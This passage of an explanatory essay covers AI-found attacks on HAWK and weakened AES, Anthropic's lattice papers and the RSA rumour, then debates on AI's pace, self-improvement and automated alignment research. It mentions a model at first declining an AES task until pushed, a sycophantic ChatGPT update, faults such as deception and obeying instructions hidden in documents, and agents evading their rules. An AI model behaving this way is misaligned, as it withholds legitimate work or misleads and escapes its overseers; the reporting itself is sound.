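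The sceptics have a good case against replacing everything at once, particularly signatures on small devices, where the new methods are bulkiest. But their case is weak against two steps an organisation can take now: listing where it uses vulnerable cryptography, which it will need to know whichever system it adopts, and turning on hybrid key exchange where its software already supports it. If a quantum computer that can break current encryption is never built, the organisation will have wasted some staff time and about two kilobytes of data per connection.

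## Do AI and quantum computing make each other more dangerous?

AI is somewhat reducing the resources needed for quantum attacks on encryption, at least in theory, and in 2026 AI models also began to find flaws in the mathematics meant to withstand such attacks. There is much less evidence that quantum computers make AI more powerful, which is usually what people have in mind when they warn about a merger of the two technologies.

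### Wadhwa and Kop's claim

The best-known version of the warning is in *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Policy* in August 2022. Wadhwa and Kop wrote that quantum computing could wreak havoc, "especially if it is combined with AI". They argued that governments had failed to regulate AI, which was crude but already harmful, and shouldn't repeat the mistake with a more powerful technology. Each extra qubit doubles the number of combinations a quantum computer can hold at once, so Wadhwa and Kop thought it might try them fast enough to crack encryption by brute force almost instantly.

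Nobody knows how to build that machine, because reading the result reveals only one random component of the combination, as Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) explains. Shor's method gets around this for public-key systems such as RSA, but it doesn't work on AES. Wadhwa and Kop are right that bank records and private messages could be exposed, but their explanation suggests that all encryption would be broken, when defenders mainly need to replace the public-key part. They also imagine a quantum internet that carries data faster than light, which is physically impossible because the receiver needs an ordinary message to make sense of what arrives.

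The ranking in their title has aged badly. They compared a future quantum computer with the AI of 2022, which they called "as self-aware as a paper clip", and ChatGPT came out three months later. The political half of their argument holds up better because it doesn't depend on how the machines work.

In a later essay, Futurium's *Quantum Event Horizon*, Kop predicts that AI agents will become "quantum-AI agents" within three to five years. These agents would be able to break today's encryption and run quantum simulations. The event horizon in the title is a point of no return, after which people can no longer foresee or steer what the technology does. Kop links it to the Collingridge dilemma and proposes an international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy.

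An AI agent could send jobs to a quantum computer over the internet, as a human researcher can. That would give the agent a new tool, but the computer's owner could refuse the jobs. Kop goes further and expects the quantum processor to make the agent's reasoning harder to inspect and to help it find loopholes in its own rules. But developers already can't trace how models on ordinary chips reach many of their answers, and no known quantum algorithm is especially good at finding loopholes. Kop also suggests a kill switch that would force a rogue agent's quantum processor to lose its quantum state. Engineers would find that easy, because they already struggle to preserve that state.

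### Can a quantum computer speed up AI?

The idea has some basis. Training a model consists largely of linear algebra on large grids of numbers, and in 2009 researchers found a quantum algorithm that solves certain systems of *n* linear equations in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of *n*. For a trillion equations, the base-2 logarithm is about 40.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed the conditions in a 2015 article in *Nature Physics*, "Read the fine print". The data first has to be loaded into the machine. Reading a trillion numbers takes a trillion steps, which cancels the advantage before the calculation starts, unless a special quantum memory can supply them all in combination. Nobody has built such a memory at a useful size. Getting the answer out is also hard, because the solution is spread across the quantum state and each reading gives only a small sample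 of it. The method therefore suits someone who wants one summary figure from data that is easy to generate. Training a frontier model instead means loading vast amounts of irregular text and reading out billions of weights.

A different approach skips the linear algebra and trains a quantum circuit directly, adjusting its settings as developers adjust a neural network's weights. Training requires finding which small changes improve the result. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that for large random circuits, nearly every change makes almost no difference, and the effect shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. Detecting the effect of one change in such a circuit with 50 qubits could take around 2⁵⁰ runs. At a thousand runs per second, that is more than 30,000 years for a single adjustment.

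Researchers have since designed circuits that avoid the flatness by staying within a small part of the possible states. Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that an ordinary computer can usually simulate such circuits, so there is often no reason to run them on a quantum computer. They did not prove this for every design, so a useful exception may exist.

Ordinary algorithms have also matched some of the claimed speed-ups. In 2016 two researchers published a quantum method for recommending products, such as films to a subscriber, that seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary one. Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate studying with Aaronson, set out to prove that no ordinary computer could match it. In 2018 she instead found an ordinary algorithm that matches it to within a polynomial factor, given equally convenient access to the data. Researchers have used the same technique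 to match several other quantum machine-learning methods.

Quantum computers have better prospects of helping AI when the data comes from a quantum system, such as a molecule or a new material, because nobody has to load it from an ordinary disk. That could eventually matter for chemistry, including dangerous chemistry. But this advantage gives little reason to expect quantum computers to speed up the training of language models, and recent rapid AI progress has come from ordinary chips.

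### AI in the quantum laboratory

Researchers already routinely use AI to improve quantum computers. A quantum computer that corrects errors produces a stream of signals that something has gone wrong, and a program called a decoder works out which errors probably caused them. Google DeepMind trained a neural network, AlphaQubit, for this job and reported the results in *Nature* in 2024. On data from Google's Sycamore processor, it made 30% fewer errors than a fast standard decoder and 6% fewer than a very accurate but slow one. AlphaQubit was too slow at the time to keep up with a superconducting machine, which checks for errors about a million times a second.

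A 30% gain is useful, but it doesn't replace hardware. Quantinuum's errors fell about twelvefold when it used more physical qubits for each logical one. AI has also helped in theory, through the November search that cut the number of gates needed to factor RSA-2048. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* notes that the result could bring forward the day a quantum computer breaks current encryption, if it lowers the resources an attack needs. That isn't certain, because the optimised circuit uses more logical qubits.

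So far, AI has made a code-breaking quantum computer a little easier to design. AI's effect on the replacement cryptography has been more surprising.

### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate to become a US post-quantum standard, and the other was on a weakened version of AES.

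HAWK uses lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a HAWK attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a suitable symmetry, meaning a way to move the lattice exactly onto itself, would reduce the task to a lattice of about half the dimension. They knew of no symmetry that worked for HAWK, but Mythos found one. The computation needed for the attack grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension reduces it enormously.

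The AES attack works on a seven-round version of AES-128, not the real cipher, which scrambles a message in 10 rounds. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. The previous best attack on seven rounds, from 2013, looked up guesses in a huge precomputed table. Mythos found a kind of fingerprint that stays the same whichever of 256 values one part of the key has, so the attacker no longer needs to guess that part.

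The Hacker News gives most of the figures for the two attacks:

| Target | Cost before | Cost after | Can anyone carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version made as a challenge | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | Yes, in under four hours on one 96-core server |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | No |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | No |
| AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds | 2⁹⁹ | about 2⁹⁰ | No |

The fall from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ cuts the work needed to attack the small version by a factor of about 67 million. The AES attack is still impractical because it would also require the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under one key, which would take over a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a detailed analysis on a consultant's site, points out that Anthropic's "200 to 800 times faster" covers only the computing time. The improvement is roughly sixfold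 when the number of messages is included.

HAWK had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos took about 60 hours to develop the attack, at a cost of around $100,000. The researcher in charge wasn't a lattice specialist and mostly managed the project. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the decisive idea as unworkable before another worked out how to use it. On AES, the model at first declined to try, judging improvement impossible, and a researcher had to keep pushing it towards harder ideas.

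Mythos needed a week for the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month of checking to become confident that it was right. Nobody has run the full attack. Anthropic tested its parts, but tested the whole method only on a toy cipher. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the HAWK result is easier to trust because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. He warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real.

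HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme the next day. Doubling the key size would have restored its strength but made it uncompetitive. A second, weaker attack on HAWK appeared as a preprint in July, and a researcher later attributed it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which makes it hard to dismiss the episode as publicity for Anthropic.

### From RSA-896 to a rumour about RSA-2048

In September, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic who had worked on the HAWK attack, used Claude to help factor RSA-896, a public challenge number 896 bits long. The computation took about 10 days and thousands of powerful chips. He did not find a faster way to factor. Factoring RSA-2048 with the best known method for ordinary computers would take tens of billions of times as much work, so the same chips would need roughly a billion years.

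Two months later a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048 itself. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) traces the leak to a mid-November workshop on lattices at MIT, where researchers learned of a new Anthropic result. On Friday 27 November Aaronson wrote on his blog that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming and that it would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday Weis linked to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers. The group promised a statement there but had not yet posted it. Elon Musk then posted that he had heard about an RSA break "from a few people".

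By Monday morning, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security was "intensively reviewing" the claim, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). The article's headline presented the review as a warning that RSA might have been cracked. No company had claimed to have broken RSA, and nobody produced a factored key. The real result came out that evening and concerned a different kind of cryptography.

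### The lattice papers

Anthropic released four papers late on 30 November US time (1 December in Europe and Asia). The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two lattice-based standards. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial when the problem grows in a certain way. For large enough problems, quasi-polynomial time grows far more slowly than exponential time.

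Such a method can be much faster on very large keys and still be useless in practice, as an invented example shows. Suppose the old attack needs 2^(*n*/4) steps for a key of size *n*, and the new one needs 2^((log₂ *n*)³). At *n* = 100,000, the new attack needs about 2⁴⁶⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2²⁵⁰⁰⁰ for the old one. At *n* = 1,000, the new attack needs about 2⁹⁹⁰ steps and the old one only 2²⁵⁰. Real keys are too small for the new attack to be faster.

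The review group described the resources needed for the actual attack as "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not break the smallest versions of the two standards. NPR gives the same figure as a number of qubits, and that many qubits would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. The discrepancy makes no practical difference because nobody could build either machine.

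The result does not affect RSA, elliptic curves, AES or hash-based signatures. According to the Russian article *Anthropic действительно совершили прорыв в криптографии, но это не взлом RSA* (2026), Anthropic found no better attacks on the main lattice systems using ordinary computers. Nobody can use the result to read today's messages, even by recording them and attacking them later with any quantum computer engineers have proposed.

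It does weaken the usual fallback when cryptographers find a better attack, which is to use a longer key. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports the review group's finding that if the standards were scaled up in a certain way, their resistance to quantum attack would grow much more slowly than people had believed.

### Structured and unstructured lattices

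Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Both kinds of scheme hide a secret list *s* in the equation *t* = *As* + *e*, but they fill the grid of numbers *A* differently. In an unstructured scheme, every number in the grid is independent. In a structured one, designers choose a few numbers and fill in the rest by a fixed rule, roughly by shifting them along one place at a time. ML-KEM-768, the middle version of the standard, uses a 768-by-768 grid of 589,824 numbers, of which only 2,304 are independent.

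The pattern makes keys small and calculations fast. FrodoKEM, a well-known unstructured scheme, has public keys about 13 times as large at a comparable level of security. But the pattern may also save work for an attacker, as HAWK's symmetry did. A June post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), which is critical of ML-KEM, quotes ML-KEM's designers as saying that the best known attacks don't use the structure. This is still true at real key sizes, because the new method is slower than the old ones. Even so, an attack that works only on structured lattices now exists, which is why Anthropic called it "a limited signal" that more weaknesses could follow.

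The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the four papers show how solving one lattice problem helps solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Such links can reassure defenders, because a scheme is probably hard to break if breaking it would also solve an older problem that no one has solved in decades.

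How worried to be about the structured kind depends on how far the resources needed for an attack can fall. The review group expects improvements soon but says it is unclear whether they could ever threaten the actual standards. Ordinary tuning wouldn't be enough. About 15 years of work on factoring RSA-2048 cut the estimated number of qubits roughly a thousandfold, or by 2¹⁰, while the resources for the lattice attack would have to fall by a factor of about 2⁹⁰⁰. New ideas can achieve more, and the one Mythos found reduced the exponent for HAWK-1024 by 106. The lattice attack would need several more ideas that bring reductions of that size, and they may not exist.

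In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a 63-page paper that claimed a fast quantum attack on a central lattice problem. Aaronson wrote in *That IACR preprint* that if lattice systems were broken, few great candidates would be left to replace them. Reviewers quickly found a fatal error in Chen's paper. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose work had inspired Shor, posted a draft with another claim that would bear on lattices, and other researchers soon answered with a theorem against his approach.

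Anthropic's result looks more solid because the company published the main claims in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify. But Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, cautions that a verified proof doesn't establish what the theorem means for security. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits added that such findings are hard to check because the machines they target don't exist.

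Outside reactions ranged widely. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a lattice cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that the attack was "very, very theoretical" and that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because only that would increase trust in it. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) takes its title from a comment by Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company. His verdict is fair about the immediate risk but too dismissive of a result that surprised specialists. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, was more concerned about systems that compute on encrypted data, which rely heavily on lattices. He wrote that researchers "desperately need" alternatives, at least as a backup.

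### A warning without details

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA, the national cyber director's office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They still wanted faster upgrades because they expected criminals and foreign adversaries to get similar AI models. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government in a joint statement that night.

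The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out that none of them named the cryptography concerned. The lattice papers alone don't explain the NSA's wording very well, since Anthropic had just said that the papers have no practical consequences for today's systems. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press report, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He said he couldn't yet give all the details.

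According to The Block, the cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter suggested that either a laboratory has found a faster way for ordinary computers to break RSA or elliptic curves, or the NSA is broadly worried about the lattice result. The second explanation doesn't fit the advice well, because the standards that the NSA wants people to adopt faster include lattice cryptography. The first fits better, but it is speculation, and a serious break of RSA would be hard to reconcile with "no immediate and widespread threat". The agencies may instead have learned of several modest results and used the week's publicity to speed up a migration they already wanted, but the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

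The advice for most organisations is the same in all three cases. The review group points out that anyone who delays the move because of the lattice papers stays on older systems that a far smaller quantum computer could break.

### Weakened, or tested in time?

In 2026, AI arguably started to weaken the new defences before most organisations had installed them. In 60 hours, a model got further than two years of expert review had against HAWK, the only lattice scheme left among the nine candidates in NIST's search for additional signature schemes. In CryptanalysisBench, a 191-task test released in July, five AI models each broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes in the harder tier. If a standard already in use were broken in the same way, organisations would need years to replace it, and some hardware could never be updated.

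Green, quoted in Willison (2026), draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. He argues that because the world is now choosing new cryptography, "this could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", provided AI doesn't end up undermining all the hard problems that cryptography depends on. A flaw found in a candidate embarrasses its designers, but it could do much more harm if it were found ten years later in millions of devices. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, a month before publication, and gave outside cryptographers and the US government drafts of the lattice papers.

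So far, the evidence on the major standards fits Green's reading better. Every published attack hit a candidate, a weakened version or an impossibly large key, and nobody has reported harm from any of them. But people may have found attacks they haven't published, and an intelligence service with a working attack would have every reason to keep it secret.

The gloomier reading seems stronger for cryptography that few experts have examined, such as the private ciphers in factory equipment. Mythos also attacked LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on a version with 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic says Mythos cut this to under 2³⁰ messages and an hour on a desktop computer, though it hasn't yet published the full details. The full cipher remains unbroken. Owners of more obscure ciphers don't know whether theirs would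 withstand attack, and the price of finding out has fallen to around $100,000, which a criminal group could afford.

AI and quantum computing could also do damage together that neither could do alone. Hybrid key exchanges, which combine an elliptic curve with the lattice-based ML-KEM, now protect much web traffic. A code-breaking quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve half. If an AI model found a practical attack on ML-KEM, anyone who had both could read all the traffic recorded under the hybrid, including traffic from years earlier. The elliptic curve would not protect against a quantum attack on lattices, because anyone able to run one could also break the curve.

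For that reason the review group recommends hybrids whose parts rest on different mathematics, and asks NIST to standardise more kinds of post-quantum system even if they are less efficient. In 2025 NIST had already chosen HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes. But AI can help attack code-based systems too. After the HAWK announcement, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen reported new AI-assisted records in attacks on McEliece, an older code-based system. After Chen's failed attack, Schneier (2024) had recommended in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that systems be built so that one algorithm can be swapped for another, because nobody can be sure which will last.

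Swapping takes time, and the weekend of rumours showed how badly the wait can go. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why it was left to "random folks like me" to reassure the public. Yu Yu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University thinks a company with a practical attack should announce that it exists, withhold the details and give everyone time to migrate. An announcement would replace rumour with fact, but it would also show every intelligence service which company to target. CBS News notes that AI companies have proved vulnerable to hackers, so the company might not be able to keep the attack secret until the migration is finished.

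## Is the pace of AI overstated?

Most critics of the alarm over AI accept that AI systems have improved quickly on tests. They argue that alarmed observers confuse inventing a technology with using it, which takes much longer. The critics are largely right about jobs and the economy. But slow adoption gives little protection against accidents inside AI companies, and in November 2026 outside investigators reported that AI was probably speeding up its own development.

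### AI as normal technology

The fullest statement of the critics' case is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI resembles a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

They separate three processes. Researchers invent methods, such as language models. Companies turn those methods into applications, such as an editor that writes code. People and organisations then adopt the applications and, often much later, rearrange their work around them. Electricity went through the same stages. A factory that bought electric motors in 1900 gained little until someone redesigned the building, because the old layout was designed around a single steam engine.

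Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors can do serious harm. In safety-critical fields, they think adoption trails the technology by decades, because a hospital, for example, has to test a system, train its staff, satisfy regulators and settle who pays when something goes wrong. In slides on the same work, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

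Medicine supports the second point better than the first. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis alarm from the records company Epic before University of Michigan researchers reported in 2021 that it had missed two-thirds of the cases at their own hospital. The developer's tests had indeed revealed little about how useful the alarm was, but the hospitals adopted it without waiting for better evidence.

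Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in several posts later in 2025. "AGI is not a milestone" denies that any threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. Even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people at most mental work, would be adopted slowly. "Could AI slow science?" considers whether researchers will produce more without making more progress.

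For policy, they recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. They think drastic measures aimed at a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is normal because its effects arrive gradually at first. That objection seems logically sound, since both camps predict slow early adoption and seeing it wouldn't show which is right.

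### How widely firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025, and 22% said yes to the same question in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of US firms would use AI by about 2031. Adoption often speeds up partway through, so that could happen sooner, but growth so far doesn't look explosive. These figures also don't measure how much each firm uses AI, which could range from an occasional email to most of its programming.

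Many firms have yet to notice a benefit from AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

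AI should show its clearest gains in programming, but writing code is only one step towards a product. People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade someone to use it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, argues in Mint that most businesses are adopting AI slowly. He writes that AI may solve a famous problem in mathematics, but his bank's chatbot still can't sort out a funds transfer, and he has to angrily demand a human. He adds that adoption may not stay slow, because AI companies need revenue to pay for their computing power. Anthropic has set up a joint venture that places its engineers inside other firms to put AI to work there, whereas factory owners in 1900 had no electricity company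 to redesign their buildings for them.

Slow adoption postpones some dangers. A bank can't lose money through an AI agent that has no access to its payments. But the break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were training and testing their models, and Hugging Face could become a victim whether or not it was a customer. Criminal groups can also adopt AI without waiting for board approval or staff training.

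### Is AI building better AI?

Inside AI companies, the people who invent the technology are also its keenest users. If their models help them build better models, which then help even more, invention could accelerate even while other businesses, such as banks, are slow to adopt AI. Using AI systems to speed up the development of their own successors is called recursive self-improvement, though some people reserve the term for a model that builds its successor with no human involved, which nobody claims to have.

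Anthropic has published the most evidence, nearly all of it about itself. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in the amount of code merged per person per day compared with 2021 to 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. In September, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and the estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same month that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

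Gary Marcus argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that the June essay showed much less than it implied. He describes the evidence as faster coding, entirely under human control, and thinks general intelligence will require new ideas. More code can also just lengthen the queue for human review.

Even so, eight times as much code probably means much more research. In July, METR (2026) applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. In one common model, researchers who used to spend half their time coding would produce 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before 2025, which is doubtful because a model can easily write 50 lines where a person would write 20.

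Staff estimates are weaker still, because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR trial (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with early-2025 AI tools randomly allowed on some. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer. When METR repeated the study, programmers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so METR (2026) thinks its newer estimate of the speedup is probably too low. In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

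### How strong the loop has to be

An AI model that helps build its successor doesn't necessarily start a self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as one that continues even if the company adds no more researchers or chips. Ideas usually get harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes research easier by enough to compensate.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In simplified notation, their condition is:

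*r* × *u* × *k* > 1

- *r* is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level.
- *u* is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point on the index.
- *k* is the number of index points gained per unit of proportional growth in efficiency.

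Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. *k* is about 6.5, based on data from past models. The loop therefore sustains itself if *u* is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. A model that is one point better would have to make research about 15% more productive, just enough to produce the next point.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, one extra point leads to a bit less than 0.6 of another, which leads to about a third of another, and so on, for a total of a little over two points. By this arithmetic, AI could more than double the benefit of an advance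 without starting an explosion.

Both sides of the comparison are uncertain. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. But the 9% is an average since early 2025, and they expect the true value to be rising. They also list a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of the threefold one would make *r* about 2.1 and the threshold only 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. The conclusion that it doesn't is a reasonable best guess, but it depends heavily on one uncertain input.

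Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that this feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than doubling its strength would be enough. On both estimates, the loop cannot yet sustain itself, but they differ greatly on how long that will remain true. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

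Several things could weaken the loop of AI improving AI before it runs away. If two processes use equal amounts of computing power and AI speeds up only one, even eliminating that process's computing needs would only double overall efficiency. Testing an idea also requires chips, however quickly a model generates it. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, a reprint from The Economist, gives negotiating to buy a collection of undigitised scientific papers as an example of work that could limit the loop. The same article warns against guessing which jobs are safe from automation, since designing algorithms seemed safe until a Google DeepMind system began doing it.

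### What METR found at Anthropic

As late as the spring, Todd judged it too early to tell in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's later estimates didn't show a doubling either. It estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in Claude Opus 5.5's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) and 1.7 times in Haiku 5.5's.

After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated in results published on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the measured increase on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models wasn't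 the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that number very uncertain and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR's figure is higher than the system cards' partly because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

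Outsiders can't fully check the finding because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised an analysis from the company.

Some remaining doubts concern the measurement itself. Infobae reports that METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence.

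Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written in a personal capacity by an OpenAI employee, relays the further objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its capabilities. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't fully answer this objection, because most of an AI company's research computing power goes to experiments, and extra experiments could also have sped up progress.

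Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that the company had already crossed that threshold. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mostly as assistants, so neither statement means that Claude is building its successor, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

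A doubled pace is evidence against the view that AI's effect on AI research is mostly hype, but it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because in Cunningham and colleagues' model a weaker loop could also double the pace. Under the same model, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the economy, because AI may improve quickly at narrow, checkable work such as making training more efficient, and slowly at the broader skills that a bank or a hospital needs. The firms in the Census series might then notice very little while the most capable systems moved further ahead of anyone's ability to test them.

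### Learning by use

Some people defend a fast pace by arguing that people learn to make a technology safe by using it. Developers can't think of everything that millions of people will try. If they release a system early and widen access step by step, the argument goes, they find its faults while it is still too weak to do great harm.

Releasing an AI system and fixing problems as they appear sometimes works. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT's main model flatter users and agree with almost anything. The update had done well in the company's automated tests, but users noticed the problem within days and OpenAI restored the earlier version. The fault was easy to see and easy to reverse, and most of the harm was small. If the same fault had led a few isolated people to stop taking their medicine, it might have taken months to find.

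Gradual release also misses rare faults. A trial of 10,000 conversations has a 63% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations. A trial of a million conversations will almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in a billion, but when 700 million people have ten conversations each per week, that fault will appear about seven times a week. This hardly matters if the fault is a rude answer, but it matters a great deal if the fault is usable help with a pathogen.

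Learning by use doesn't work when the first failure can't be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, or as would happen with an engineered disease. It can also fail when models are replaced too quickly. A developer that needs three months to understand how people misuse a model, but replaces it after two, is always learning about the previous model. Some of those lessons carry over, but the developer can't use a weak model to find faults that appear only in a strong one.

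For these reasons, a developer can sensibly release a customer-service chatbot step by step while keeping an agent with strong hacking skills away from the public. But even a withheld agent has to run somewhere, and the argument depends on having a safe place to make mistakes. The summer's break-ins showed that a developer's own test environment may not be safe enough.

A related argument holds that the models themselves have to learn by use. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* proposes that neither people nor machines get good at solving problems without a supply of them, which comes only from slow, costly contact with the real world. If so, a company couldn't produce a broadly superintelligent system inside a data centre, and everyone else would see one coming. The essay presents this as a suspicion, and it is less convincing for skills a model can practise on a server,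 such as breaking into computers, than for those it can't, such as running a hospital.

### Can safety research speed up too?

If AI can speed up the research that makes models more capable, it might also speed up the research that makes them safe. An experiment from August 2026 offers some hope. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), leaking private information, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

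Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results. They were not allowed to use test questions or to copy answers from a stronger model. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

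(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

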